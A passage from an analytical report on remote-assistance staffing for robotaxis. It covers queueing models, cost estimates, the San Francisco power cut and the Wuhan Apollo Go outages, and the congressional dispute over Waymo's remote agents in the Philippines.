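Erlang C also assumes that requests are independent, meaning that a request from one car doesn't change the likelihood of a request from another. This is reasonable when one car is stuck behind a delivery van and another, across town, can't work out how to get past some cones. It fails when many cars meet the same blocked road or power cut, as in San Francisco.

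In the example, suppose 100 extra cars ask for help within a few seconds of each other. The total for that hour is 1,100 requests, still below the 1,200 that 20 agents can answer. But the agents also have to handle the usual requests, so they would need about half an hour to clear the queue. A company that planned from hourly totals would not anticipate this delay.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies tasks that arrive in batches under a proposed system called look-ahead assistance. When a car expects trouble ahead, software simulates many ways the scene could develop and sends each one to a different remote person, so the car has a set of human answers by the time it reaches the spot. One car's request therefore creates many tasks at once, and larger batches are safer because they cover more of what might happen.

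In their model, requests arrive irregularly, at a rate that changes over time, and in batches of random size. They prove that as batch size and staff numbers grow together, the queue behaves like a reservoir that fills in sudden downpours and drains steadily in between. They use this result to calculate how many people a centre needs per task in a typical batch to keep the risk of overload below a chosen level. The centre can aim to start at least part of each new batch at once or, more strictly, all of it. These aims are the same for single requests, but with batches the stricter one requires more staff.

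A standard result from queueing theory roughly indicates the effect. If the 1,000 hourly requests in the example arrived in 100 batches of ten, the workload would still be 16.7 erlangs. But assuming enough staff to start every task immediately, the number of open tasks would vary about 2.3 times as widely, so the centre would need roughly 2.3 times as many spare agents.

Daw and colleagues conclude that, even with 2018 technology, a remote centre needs far fewer people than a fleet with a safety driver in each car. That seems right, but their evidence on how often cars need help comes from California's disengagement reports, which record when test cars with safety drivers left automated mode. None of the seven companies describes using look-ahead assistance in its letter to Markey. The model is more useful as a warning about batches than as a prediction of how many staff a robotaxi fleet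 needs today.

### A whole country and a Dutch province

Goodall also uses disengagements to estimate how many remote operators could support all driving in the United States. He assumes one request for help per 397 hours of driving, which was Waymo's disengagement rate in California in 2018, and five minutes of help per request. He calculates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the about 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment, or more than 600 moving vehicles for each operator employed.

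Waymo's staffing suggests this is far too optimistic for today's robotaxis. On Goodall's assumptions, 1,600 moving cars would send about four requests an hour, enough to keep one person busy for 20 minutes. Waymo had 70 people on duty. Some were spare or dealing with crashes, but that can't explain such a large gap. A disengagement is a different event from a request. Waymo's cars may request help when they could have continued safely, or to have someone check the cabin, and neither would have counted as a disengagement.

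Goodall is mainly interested in what happens when everyone needs help at once. He imagines a government that confines people to their homes by jamming wireless signals, marking roads as closed on digital maps, or putting out traffic cones that driverless cars will obey. If the cars had no steering wheels, passengers could not drive around the restrictions, and remote operators would have to do it for them. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at a time, nearly eight times the number of operators in the whole country. Those operators would also have to drive entire trips instead of helping for five minutes, so the queue would hardly move. The scenario is extreme, but it shows that a staffing level that is more than enough for independent requests can be far too low when requests arrive simultaneously.

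Driving entire trips remotely takes many more people, even on a normal day. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulates this for lorries in the Dutch province of South Holland. The simulation assigns remote drivers to a random 1% of about 124,000 daily delivery tours, which come from a model calibrated on real trip records. An operator drives a lorry to its next stop and can then switch to another while the first is loading. Each takeover lasts up to three minutes, and operators may not drive for more than four and a half hours without a 45-minute rest, which they can split into shorter breaks.

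With 0.6 operators per lorry, or 1.7 lorries per operator, the tours finished on time and the company needed 40% fewer drivers. With 0.5 operators per lorry, lorries waited 4 to 10 minutes on average and the work took 5% to 10% longer. With 0.3 operators per lorry and a nine-hour shift, lorries that joined the queue waited about 85 minutes on average, and the tours took 86% longer to finish. The same ratio worked much better when the centre ran for 24 hours, because demand was less concentrated. Average waits were then 4 to 12 minutes, with 250 operators driving 800 lorries.

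Madadi and colleagues calculate the labour saving by comparing paid hours. In one case, 125 operators replaced 250 drivers but needed 598 minutes instead of 560, so the saving was 47% rather than 50%. The calculation assumes equal wages and leaves out the work lorry drivers do besides driving. It also omits the cost of idle lorries, and including that cost would make low staffing less attractive.

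The savings in lorry fleets depend on loading stops, when a lorry doesn't need a driver. Taxis stop only briefly to pick people up, so remote driving saves fewer drivers. Madadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced the number of drivers in a taxi fleet by up to 27%, or at most about 1.4 taxis per driver. Much higher ratios are possible only if the software does nearly all the driving.

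### What the ratio means for cost

Suppose a remote agent costs an employer $30 an hour, including overheads. This figure is invented, and the true average for Waymo is probably lower because half its agents work in the Philippines. Seventy agents would cost $2,100 an hour. Waymo was providing about 2,400 rides an hour in February, so remote assistance would add about 88 cents to each ride. Paying someone at the same rate to sit in each of the 1,600 moving cars would cost about $20 a ride.

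Most of the saving comes from the first few cars per person. Having one person look after two moving cars instead of one would save $10 a ride, while halving Waymo's agents from 70 to 35 would save only 44 cents. That is a small gain per ride for the risk of longer queues, but the total across a large fleet gives the company more reason to accept that risk. At the February ratio, the 20,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would need about 467 agents on duty, costing roughly $120 million a year, and halving that number would save $60 million.

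McNamara calls remote agents a relatively small portion of the staff who support Waymo's fleet, alongside mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. In *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, Salvador (2026) reports research suggesting that robotaxis redistribute work among jobs instead of eliminating it. She also cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that there were about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025. At Waymo's ratio, all of them together would need fewer than 200 remote agents on duty.

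Cutting remote staff can increase other labour costs. At equal wages, an hour of a roadside worker's time costs as much as 60 one-minute answers from a remote agent. If longer queues leave more cars stranded, or tired agents solve fewer problems, the company has to send out more roadside crews. It could then report more cars per agent while spending more on labour per ride.

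## When many cars ask for help at once

In a correlated surge, one outside event makes many cars request help at the same time. The same event may also slow the mobile network and block the streets. Hiring more agents helps only when requests are reaching the operations centre and waiting there for a person, so it doesn't help a car whose request never arrives or one that has its answer but is stuck behind a bus.

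Robotaxis stopped in large numbers in San Francisco in December 2025, in Wuhan in March 2026 and in San Francisco again in July 2026. More agents would probably have made a real difference only in the first case.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution in the company's early days, and that the check had worked in smaller power cuts.

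Waymo (2026) later described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. It explained that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until an agent responds. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, based on emergency calls, fire dispatch records and reports from transit operators.

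| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars cope | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
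| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo on the way delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted, under the commission's definition, as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, though some news reports described it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

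The figure probably overstates how often cars were waiting for an agent. Waymo points out that it includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. The figure also doesn't show how long the stops lasted, so a car that waited two minutes counts the same as one that blocked a street for forty. Waymo at first refused to give even the total, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

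### Staff or software?

By Waymo's account, the immediate problem was a shortage of agents, which left requests waiting. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile service. That may have made the problem worse, but Waymo does not mention cars losing their connection in its explanation.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of those crossings fell in the busiest hour and each produced a request that took an agent 30 seconds, the requests would have required about 29 hours of work, enough to occupy 29 agents for that hour. Those are high guesses. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for the whole country two months later, so a surge of that size could have caused a backlog.

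But Waymo says its cars request confirmation only occasionally. If one crossing in ten produced a request, three agents could have handled them all. Either the cars requested confirmation much more often than "occasionally" suggests, or each answer took much longer than 30 seconds, or the jammed streets led to many other kinds of request. Waymo hasn't released the request counts needed to tell which.

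Thirty extra agents might have prevented the backlog, but they would have had little to do on almost any other day. It was cheaper to change the software rule that kept cars waiting at junctions they could often have crossed by taking their turn.

Neither explanation fully accounts for what happened. The firefighters at the substation had to move a car more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes. Most of the city's reports came after Waymo had suspended rides, probably because the cars still had to return to their depots through the same dark junctions.

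### Fifty-three minutes on hold

City officials questioned Waymo at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. Much of their anger was about the hotline Waymo runs for police, firefighters and dispatchers. The hotline is separate from the channel Waymo's cars use, but it was also overloaded on the night of the power cut. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

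Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said Mayor Daniel Lurie had to contact Waymo's executives himself and reached them almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. He had also intervened in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response before a text from him got the company to act, according to SFMTA.

Hiring more staff solves this problem if the person who answers can get a car moved. A state law in force since July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds.

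At the hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, took full responsibility for the "communication gaps". KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also quotes Carroll's complaint that her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance". Waymo says its own crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two cars. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved Waymos, and SFMTA thinks the true number is higher because crews in an emergency have more urgent work than writing reports. Immobilised Waymos also blocked public transit in seven recorded incidents, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

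Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis. The stuck cars were a modest part of the city's workload, but each one tied up people whom others were trying to reach.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected, and Gioino (2026) gives roughly the same number. Some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

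One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but after ten minutes nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button, and a customer service worker answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger's SOS calls kept getting cut off by the system, and he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

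The best clue to the cause comes from a third passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. About half an hour later an automated message mentioned a "network issue". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. So the car could still drive and had somewhere to go. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks the link between the cars and Baidu's central systems had failed, not the driving software.

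*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a commentary by 数智研究社 (2026), states this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered the cars' programmed minimal-risk response, stopping where they were. It doesn't name a source. Baidu suspended the service the next day and partly restored it in outlying districts in August. As of early September, Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

If Zhu is right, more agents would have made little difference, because they could not have connected to the cars. More people on the phones would have comforted passengers, and more field staff would have reached them sooner. But the main fault would lie in the central systems and in how the cars behaved without them.

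If one car loses contact and stops in its lane, it is a nuisance, but a single roadside crew can deal with it. When a hundred cars do this at the same time, the crews can't reach them all, and the cars block each other's way out. Cars in a fleet therefore need to be able to drive to a safe stopping place without a connection. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to manage on their own when the connection or the remote help fails.

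In a long power cut or an earthquake, cars might need help more often than usual and have no network to request it over. A car waiting for an answer then needs a time limit, after which it pulls over or, if the junction is clear, drives on.

### The Fourth of July jams

In another incident in San Francisco, gridlock left dozens of Waymos motionless on the evening of 4 July 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). According to KQED, Lurie afterwards urged California to regulate robotaxis more tightly, and Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who had called the March hearing, sent a letter of inquiry.

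Blocked streets seem to be the main bottleneck when many cars request help at once, though the evidence is thin. A count of stopped cars doesn't show whether they caused the jam or were caught in it. Even if an agent responds to a request immediately, a car on a full street has nowhere to go. If its battery runs out while it waits, it needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. More agents would help only the cars that have room to move and are waiting for an agent's response.

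### Letting cars go without asking

Waymo responded to the power cut mainly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context for interpreting what they detect. For example, a camera may have trouble telling a dead signal from one hidden by glare, but a dead signal is much more likely when the whole district has no power.

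The drawback is that more cars cross junctions without a human checking first. The blackout marking covers a whole district, but the danger depends on conditions at each junction. The power may just have come back, or a police officer may be directing traffic, as officers were in parts of San Francisco that night. An agent might spot an officer the software misses.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent's check prevents a mistake. If the check prevented one at 1 in 1,000 crossings, dropping it for all 7,000 would have allowed seven mistakes, mostly in slow traffic. That might be acceptable if it got an ambulance through 40 minutes sooner. If the rate were 1 in 50, dropping the check would have allowed 140 mistakes and would look reckless. Both rates are hypothetical, but Waymo could work out the real one from how often its agents said "no" at dark signals. Its filing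 doesn't include that number.

The check is also less reliable during a surge. Agents can make mistakes, as the one in Austin did about the school bus, and a long queue gives them a reason to hurry.

### Choosing which car to help first

Waymo has also created a triage system for ranking operational problems, according to the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing (SFCTA). Ranking can get urgent cases help sooner without extra staff. Suppose 200 cars are waiting and 20 agents each spend a minute per car. The last car waits about ten minutes in any order, but a car blocking an ambulance can move to the front and get an answer in about two minutes.

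The car may not recognise the ambulance, and in December the people who knew it was there were on hold. The hotline and the agents' queue therefore have to be connected, so that a dispatcher's call moves a car up the list.

The order also matters because robotaxis can block one another. Smith noticed this in photographs of the power cut, which he discussed in an essay for Stanford CIS, a research centre at the university's law school. Freeing the third car in a line achieves nothing until the first has moved. He thinks this is hard to manage if the company treats every car as independent, as it does when software hands each request to the next free agent. One person with a map of the whole jam might help more than several extra agents.

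### More people or fewer cars

The obvious way to deal with a shortage of agents is to keep staff in reserve. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the company can provide more remote assistance as demand rises. Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he couldn't say how many people it had added.

How quickly extra agents can start matters as much as how many there are. Rides were suspended less than an hour after the surge began, so an agent called in from home might have logged on just as the service closed. People already at work in other jobs who keep up their certification would be more useful. Waymo's new internal alert, which goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, should give them a few more minutes.

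Failover between centres protects against the loss of one centre, but it adds no capacity in a surge, when the agents in every centre are already busy. It also can't restore the connection between a car and a mast that has no power. Interiano writes that Aurora has failover plans for network trouble, but the company's better protection is that its trucks can pull off the road without an answer from a remote agent.

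Zoox withdraws cars when its tacticians are overloaded, which reduces the number of requests. Doing this early enough is difficult, because a company that withdraws its cars when the first traffic light loses power also loses fares and strands riders, perhaps for a power cut that ends in ten minutes. Waymo delayed suspending its service in December partly because the utility's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic and partly, Cooper said, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. A rule set in advance, such as taking no new bookings in a district once the average wait for an agent passes one minute, would make the decision depend less on such hopes.

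Cars withdrawn from service should also stay off the road if they can. Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back in waves, which was sensible because parked cars don't send requests for help. Sending the whole fleet back at once would have put every car through the junctions with unlit traffic lights again.

### Sending someone to the car

Field crews can be slow to arrive because they travel on the same streets as the stuck cars. In the case of the delayed ambulance, the city first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 it was asking when a crew would arrive. Crews stationed around the city beforehand would have a shorter trip. The idea of paying workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars also came up at the hearing, though a courier would need training and authority to drive one away.

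The job falls to firefighters and police officers because they are often there already. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said they can ask Waymo to move a car remotely, but sometimes they can't get through and sometimes the remote staff can't move it.

It would be better to keep robotaxis away from emergencies altogether. San Francisco sends robotaxi companies "avoid the area" messages about emergencies. It sent two about the fire near Grant Avenue on the night of the power cut, but a Waymo still blocked a fire crew heading there. The city wants these messages to go straight into the cars' software, but in March Cooper would not commit to that. A bill that Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced in July would require companies to let authorities close areas to robotaxis digitally, and Waymo supports it.

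## Remote staff abroad and the dispute in Congress

When a Waymo car requests help, the person who answers may be in the Philippines. This became widely known on 4 February 2026, when the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee. By the end of March, two members of Congress had asked for federal investigations, and Waymo's six rivals had told Senator Markey that all their remote staff work in the United States.

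### From the hearing to the report

Markey already suspected that some of the seven companies used staff overseas, and had written to them the day before the hearing. He asked for the location of every centre and said it was critical that all remote assistance take place in the United States. At the hearing he described a Waymo car phoning "a human friend for help", much as Waymo does in its own explainer, and asked Peña whether any of the remote staff were abroad. Peña said that some were.

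Peña's answer went viral, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) traces the first wide attention to coverage by People.com. Many outlets and social media accounts then misreported the answer as an admission that people in the Philippines drive the cars, according to techyes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines* (2026). Waymo had publicly described its remote help since 2024, so the main new information was the helpers' location.

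Waymo may have contributed to the confusion. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman complains that the company had an excellent opportunity at the hearing to deny that its Philippine staff are drivers, but dodged the question. He asked to see any written denial. McNamara comes close to one in a letter to Markey of 17 February, writing, "We do not utilize remote drivers."

The letter also gave the first details of the overseas operation. Waymo has four centres: one in Arizona, one in Michigan, and two in Philippine cities that McNamara does not name. About half its agents work in the Philippines, where outside vendors oversee them under Waymo's supervision. The Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, handles crashes.

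Also on 17 February, Representative Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate the Philippine staff, citing road safety, situational awareness and national security. The department said it would respond to him, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Markey's office published its report on 31 March, drawing on the letters and on follow-up correspondence. The office made five findings:

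- No company would disclose how often its cars get human help.
- Only Waymo uses remote staff overseas.
- Only at Waymo does a substantial share of the remote staff lack a US driving licence.
- Latency varies between companies, and each seems to set its own limit.
- Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, which the office doubts because of the school bus in Austin.

The two findings about Waymo overlap almost completely, since the staff without US licences are the staff in the Philippines. The report's strongest evidence concerns what the companies withheld. Its evidence that working from abroad is dangerous is weaker, consisting of Waymo's latency figures, a network company's general explainer on delay, and the possibility that foreign law applies. None of this shows that an agent in the Philippines has ever caused a problem on the road.

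In a letter sent the same day, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote operations across the industry. He was more measured in the letter, writing that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

### What has happened since

Markey's office promised a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, and for latency and reporting. As of early December 2026, he did not appear to have introduced it. His AV Safety Data Act is a separate bill he introduced on 29 January, before the hearing. It would require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries, but would not restrict where anyone works.

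NHTSA doesn't appear to have answered Markey publicly either. In July, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, confronted the industry about a different issue, cars that get in the way at emergency scenes. He gave companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix this but did not open a formal safety investigation, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

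Efforts to require remote staff to work in the United States have advanced furthest in a bill about trucks. On 22 May, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport package. It would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers for driverless commercial vehicles to be "physically located within the United States" or a US territory (quoted in Hoodline, *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash*, 2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the committee vote, although its title suggests that the full House had passed the bill. The article explains that a different committee handles the safety of ordinary cars and had not agreed on its own bill for driverless ones. The clause would therefore not apply to Waymo's robotaxis,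 and Aurora's truck specialists are already in Texas and Pennsylvania.

The package had not become law by November. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, criticizes the committee's likely Democratic leader for wanting to use the package as the starting point for next year's bill, so the clause may return. California has passed a law with its own location rule, but according to CalMatters the rule covers remote drivers, and Waymo's agents only give advice.

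McNamara wrote in his letter that he expects Waymo to keep a mix of local and international staff as it expands around the world. The company has not announced any withdrawal from the Philippines.

### Whom the companies hire

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence required | Who employs or oversees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US | Aurora |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | May Mobility |
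| Motional | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for physical disability | Not stated |
| Nuro | United States; cities not stated | US | Not stated |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto | US, held for at least three years | Tesla |
| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two Philippine cities | Philippine licence for staff there | Vendors oversee the Philippine staff; not stated for the others |
| Zoox | Several US centres; cities not stated | Valid licence; country not stated | Not stated |

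Some rivals present this as a selling point. Steakley writes that Tesla wants its technology "developed, manufactured, and supported in America", and Interiano stresses that Aurora's specialists are employees who can receive bonuses and shares. Others qualify their statements. Wempe says Motional's agents are all in Las Vegas "at this time", and Owens's assurance covers only the assistants who supervise Nuro's vehicles in the United States.

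A small team is also easier to keep in one country. May Mobility calls its team relatively small, and most of its agents work a day shift, while Waymo had about 70 people on duty around the clock. Waymo's rivals show that US-only staffing is possible, but May Mobility, with one room of agents in Ann Arbor, has not faced the costs that Waymo would.

Waymo's stated vetting requirements are as strict as any other company's. Applicants need five years without driving offences and must pass a criminal background check. In the Philippines, they also need upper-intermediate English (B2 on the European scale), and Waymo continuously checks that their licences remain valid. Every three months, it gives 45% of its agents a random drug and alcohol test. If each selection is independent, about one agent in eleven would go a year without being tested.

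Markey had warned in February that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober. The companies' answers describe drug tests or bans on working under the influence, so they already claimed to follow most of the practices he was concerned about. But these are internal policies, which a company can relax when it needs more staff. Nuro's assistants in California are a partial exception, because the state's motor vehicle department reviews the assistants and adds them to the company's permits.

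### Does distance cause a dangerous delay?

In his February letters, Markey treated it as obvious that distance makes remote assistance more dangerous. McNamara replied that the route through the network matters more than the physical distance. Markey's office then pointed out that Waymo's own median one-way latency is 100 milliseconds longer from abroad.

The difference is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to answer. It would matter far more to someone steering a car remotely. Among these companies, only Tesla allows remote steering, and its operators are in Texas and California.

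Markey makes a better argument when he raises weather and natural disasters. He asked Waymo for its worst-case latency, but the company gave only typical figures. If a storm or a damaged undersea cable cut off both Philippine centres while half the agents on duty were there, the other 35 would each have about 86 cars instead of 43. Agents who had been busy more than half the time would fall behind. McNamara doesn't say how quickly Waymo could add agents or whether the American centres could handle all the work.

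This problem comes from having too many agents behind one connection, so a single large centre in Arizona could have it too. In this respect, having agents in two countries is better than having them all in one, provided that either group can manage alone for a while.

The time difference may even be an advantage of using agents in the Philippines. When it is 9 p.m. in Arizona it is noon in Manila, so agents there can cover an American night during their own afternoon and evening. They might make fewer mistakes helping a car at 4 a.m. Arizona time if it is 7 p.m. for them. McNamara lists a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. but doesn't say which centres work it, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo uses this advantage.

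The truck bill also fits poorly with the argument about delay. It would allow an agent in Guam, a US territory more than 9,000 kilometres from California, but not one in Toronto or Tijuana. A limit in milliseconds would address delay directly. A rule based on location makes more sense as a way to keep the work under American law or to keep the jobs in the country.

### Does a foreign licence mean ignorance of American roads?

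Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American exam, because the rules of the road almost certainly differ. McNamara responds that Waymo trains its Philippine agents on local road rules and certifies them for each type of request.

The office is surely right that a Philippine exam doesn't test American rules, but an American exam tests only one state's rules, and agents in Michigan handle requests from cars in Texas. An early draft of California's new law, analysed by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, went further by requiring remote assistants to hold a California licence. That would probably have ruled out most of Waymo's agents in Arizona and Michigan, since Americans normally get a licence where they live. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to the requirement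 as an arbitrary geographic restriction.

A licence also certifies abilities that an agent doesn't need. The office mentions in a footnote that a few of Motional's agents can't get a licence because of a physical disability, and it treats this as markedly different from Waymo's policy. The two do differ in scale, but someone who can't press a brake pedal may still know what a flashing red light means. Accepting this exception means accepting that an agent can have the knowledge without the licence.

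A licence holder usually has years of practice, which a short course can't easily supply. An American driver has encountered hundreds of school buses and knows roughly what a worker with a sign is about to do. This experience probably makes little difference when an agent checks whether a rider has left rubbish on the seat, but it could matter a good deal when the agent has to interpret a police officer's gesture or a temporary sign for the car.

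A sensible requirement would therefore depend on the type of request an agent handles. Waymo already sorts its agents this way, and its tests for each type could measure the relevant knowledge better than any licence. However, McNamara doesn't publish the tests or their pass marks. TÜV SÜD's audit doesn't make up for this, because the auditors visited only one centre, and McNamara doesn't say in which country.

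Everyone on Waymo's Event Response Team works in the United States, which gives critics a reason to doubt that location makes no difference. McNamara describes the team's members as the most senior and experienced agents, which explains why they get the difficult work but not why none of them is in Manila. Perhaps they are all in the United States because they have to talk to American police and riders. Waymo may also agree with its critics that familiarity with the country helps when something has gone badly wrong.

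### Do foreign centres escape American law?

In the most alarming scenario in Markey's letters, hostile actors storm an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo's agents in the Philippines don't have that kind of control. They only advise, and the tool for moving a stopped car slowly onto the shoulder is reserved for the American team. Of the seven companies, Tesla has the remote controls closest to what Markey fears, and it keeps them in the United States.

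A milder version of the threat is realistic. Someone who took over a centre or bribed an agent could give wrong answers to one car after another, and a car may act on a wrong answer, as one in Austin did. McNamara's defences are encrypted links, hardware login keys, company-managed devices, badge-controlled rooms and a ban on personal phones. These would help in any country, and an insider in Arizona could give the same wrong answers as one abroad.

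Markey's office also says that overseas centres may be subject to foreign laws instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection, a concern that is harder to dismiss. Waymo is an American company operating on American streets, so moving an agent to Manila doesn't release it from its own duties, but it does make enforcement harder. An American investigator can visit a centre in Michigan and compel an agent to testify, but would need a foreign government's cooperation, or Waymo's, to do the same in the Philippines. If Waymo uses a vendor, there is also another company between the regulator and the agent.

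McNamara doesn't address this point. He notes instead that Waymo supports the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, but that rule deals with national security risks from foreign hardware and software and has little bearing on American equipment that people use from abroad.

Waymo's cabin checks presumably require a view inside the car, and some of the Philippine agents probably have that view, since they do the less complex work. Markey asked how long companies keep such data and who can see it. McNamara explained the access controls but did not say how long Waymo keeps recordings. DuPuis says May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to agents after a session ends. Motional's agents cannot see the cabin. Either limit would protect riders' privacy better than moving the agents to another country.

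### Jobs and pay

Neither Markey's letters nor his report mentions lost jobs, but Waymo and Tesla both defended their effect on jobs in their replies. Steakley of Tesla writes of "meaningful, high-quality American jobs". McNamara of Waymo writes that the number of agents "pales in comparison" with the local jobs that Waymo's service creates.

His comparison is accurate but beside the point, because those cars would need mechanics wherever the agents sat. The number of agents' jobs abroad is more relevant. Keeping 35 agents on duty in the Philippines around the clock takes about 150 people working 40-hour weeks. If Waymo reached its target of 20,000 cars with the same number of agents per car and the same share of them abroad, that number would rise to nearly 1,000.

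Roughly 1,600 Waymo cars were moving at a typical moment in February, and putting a driver in each would have taken about 6,700 full-time people. Not every robotaxi ride replaces a ride with a human driver, but even if only half did, automation would account for more than 20 times as many jobs as offshoring, making it a much larger employment objection to Waymo than the Philippine centres.

Moving the work to the United States also looks affordable. Suppose an agent costs $30 an hour in the United States and $10 through a vendor in the Philippines, both invented figures. Replacing 35 Philippine agents would then cost an extra $700 an hour, or about 30 cents a ride at the February rate. A US-only rule could be more of a nuisance if other countries copied it. Agents in Arizona would count as offshore under a British or Japanese version, for example, so Waymo would need separate staff for each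 country and would lose some of the efficiency of a shared pool.

McNamara does not say what the Philippine agents earn or what the vendors charge. He does say that team leads coach agents every month and review a sample of their answers, and that a wellness programme screens them for mental overload. He doesn't say whether the vendors pay agents who are retraining after losing their certification over a mistake. Whether they are paid could affect how willing agents are to report errors that nobody else has noticed.

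### Whether agents abroad make more mistakes

The wrong answer in Austin came from an agent in Michigan, so the usual objections to offshore staff don't explain it. But one error isn't enough evidence that the two groups are equally accurate. With half the agents in each country, a single mistake by an agent in Michigan would be unsurprising even if agents in the Philippines made twice as many.

Waymo could settle most of this with the scores it already keeps on its agents' answers. Where agents in both countries hold the same certificate, chance largely decides who gets which question, so comparing their scores would be close to a randomized experiment. Waymo would have to compare answers to the same type of question at the same time of day, because its American staff get the hardest work and might otherwise look worse than they are.

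Comparing agents' error rates by country would not require reviewing many answers. If agents in one country were wrong 1% of the time and those in the other 2%, about 2,300 answers from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Markey asked about crashes and near misses in which remote staff had played a part, and for staff numbers and latency at each location, but he did not ask for error rates by location.

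## What US and European law requires of remote operators

Legislators wrote traffic law for a driver who sits in the car, holds a licence, and can be fined at the roadside. To regulate remote operators, they have to decide whether these operators count as drivers, what licence and training they need, where they may work, how many cars each may handle, how good the connection to the car must be, and who is liable for mistakes. The first question matters most because rules on licences, drink-driving and traffic fines already apply to drivers. An operator who only advises the car may face no such rules until legislators write new ones.

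### No national standard in the United States

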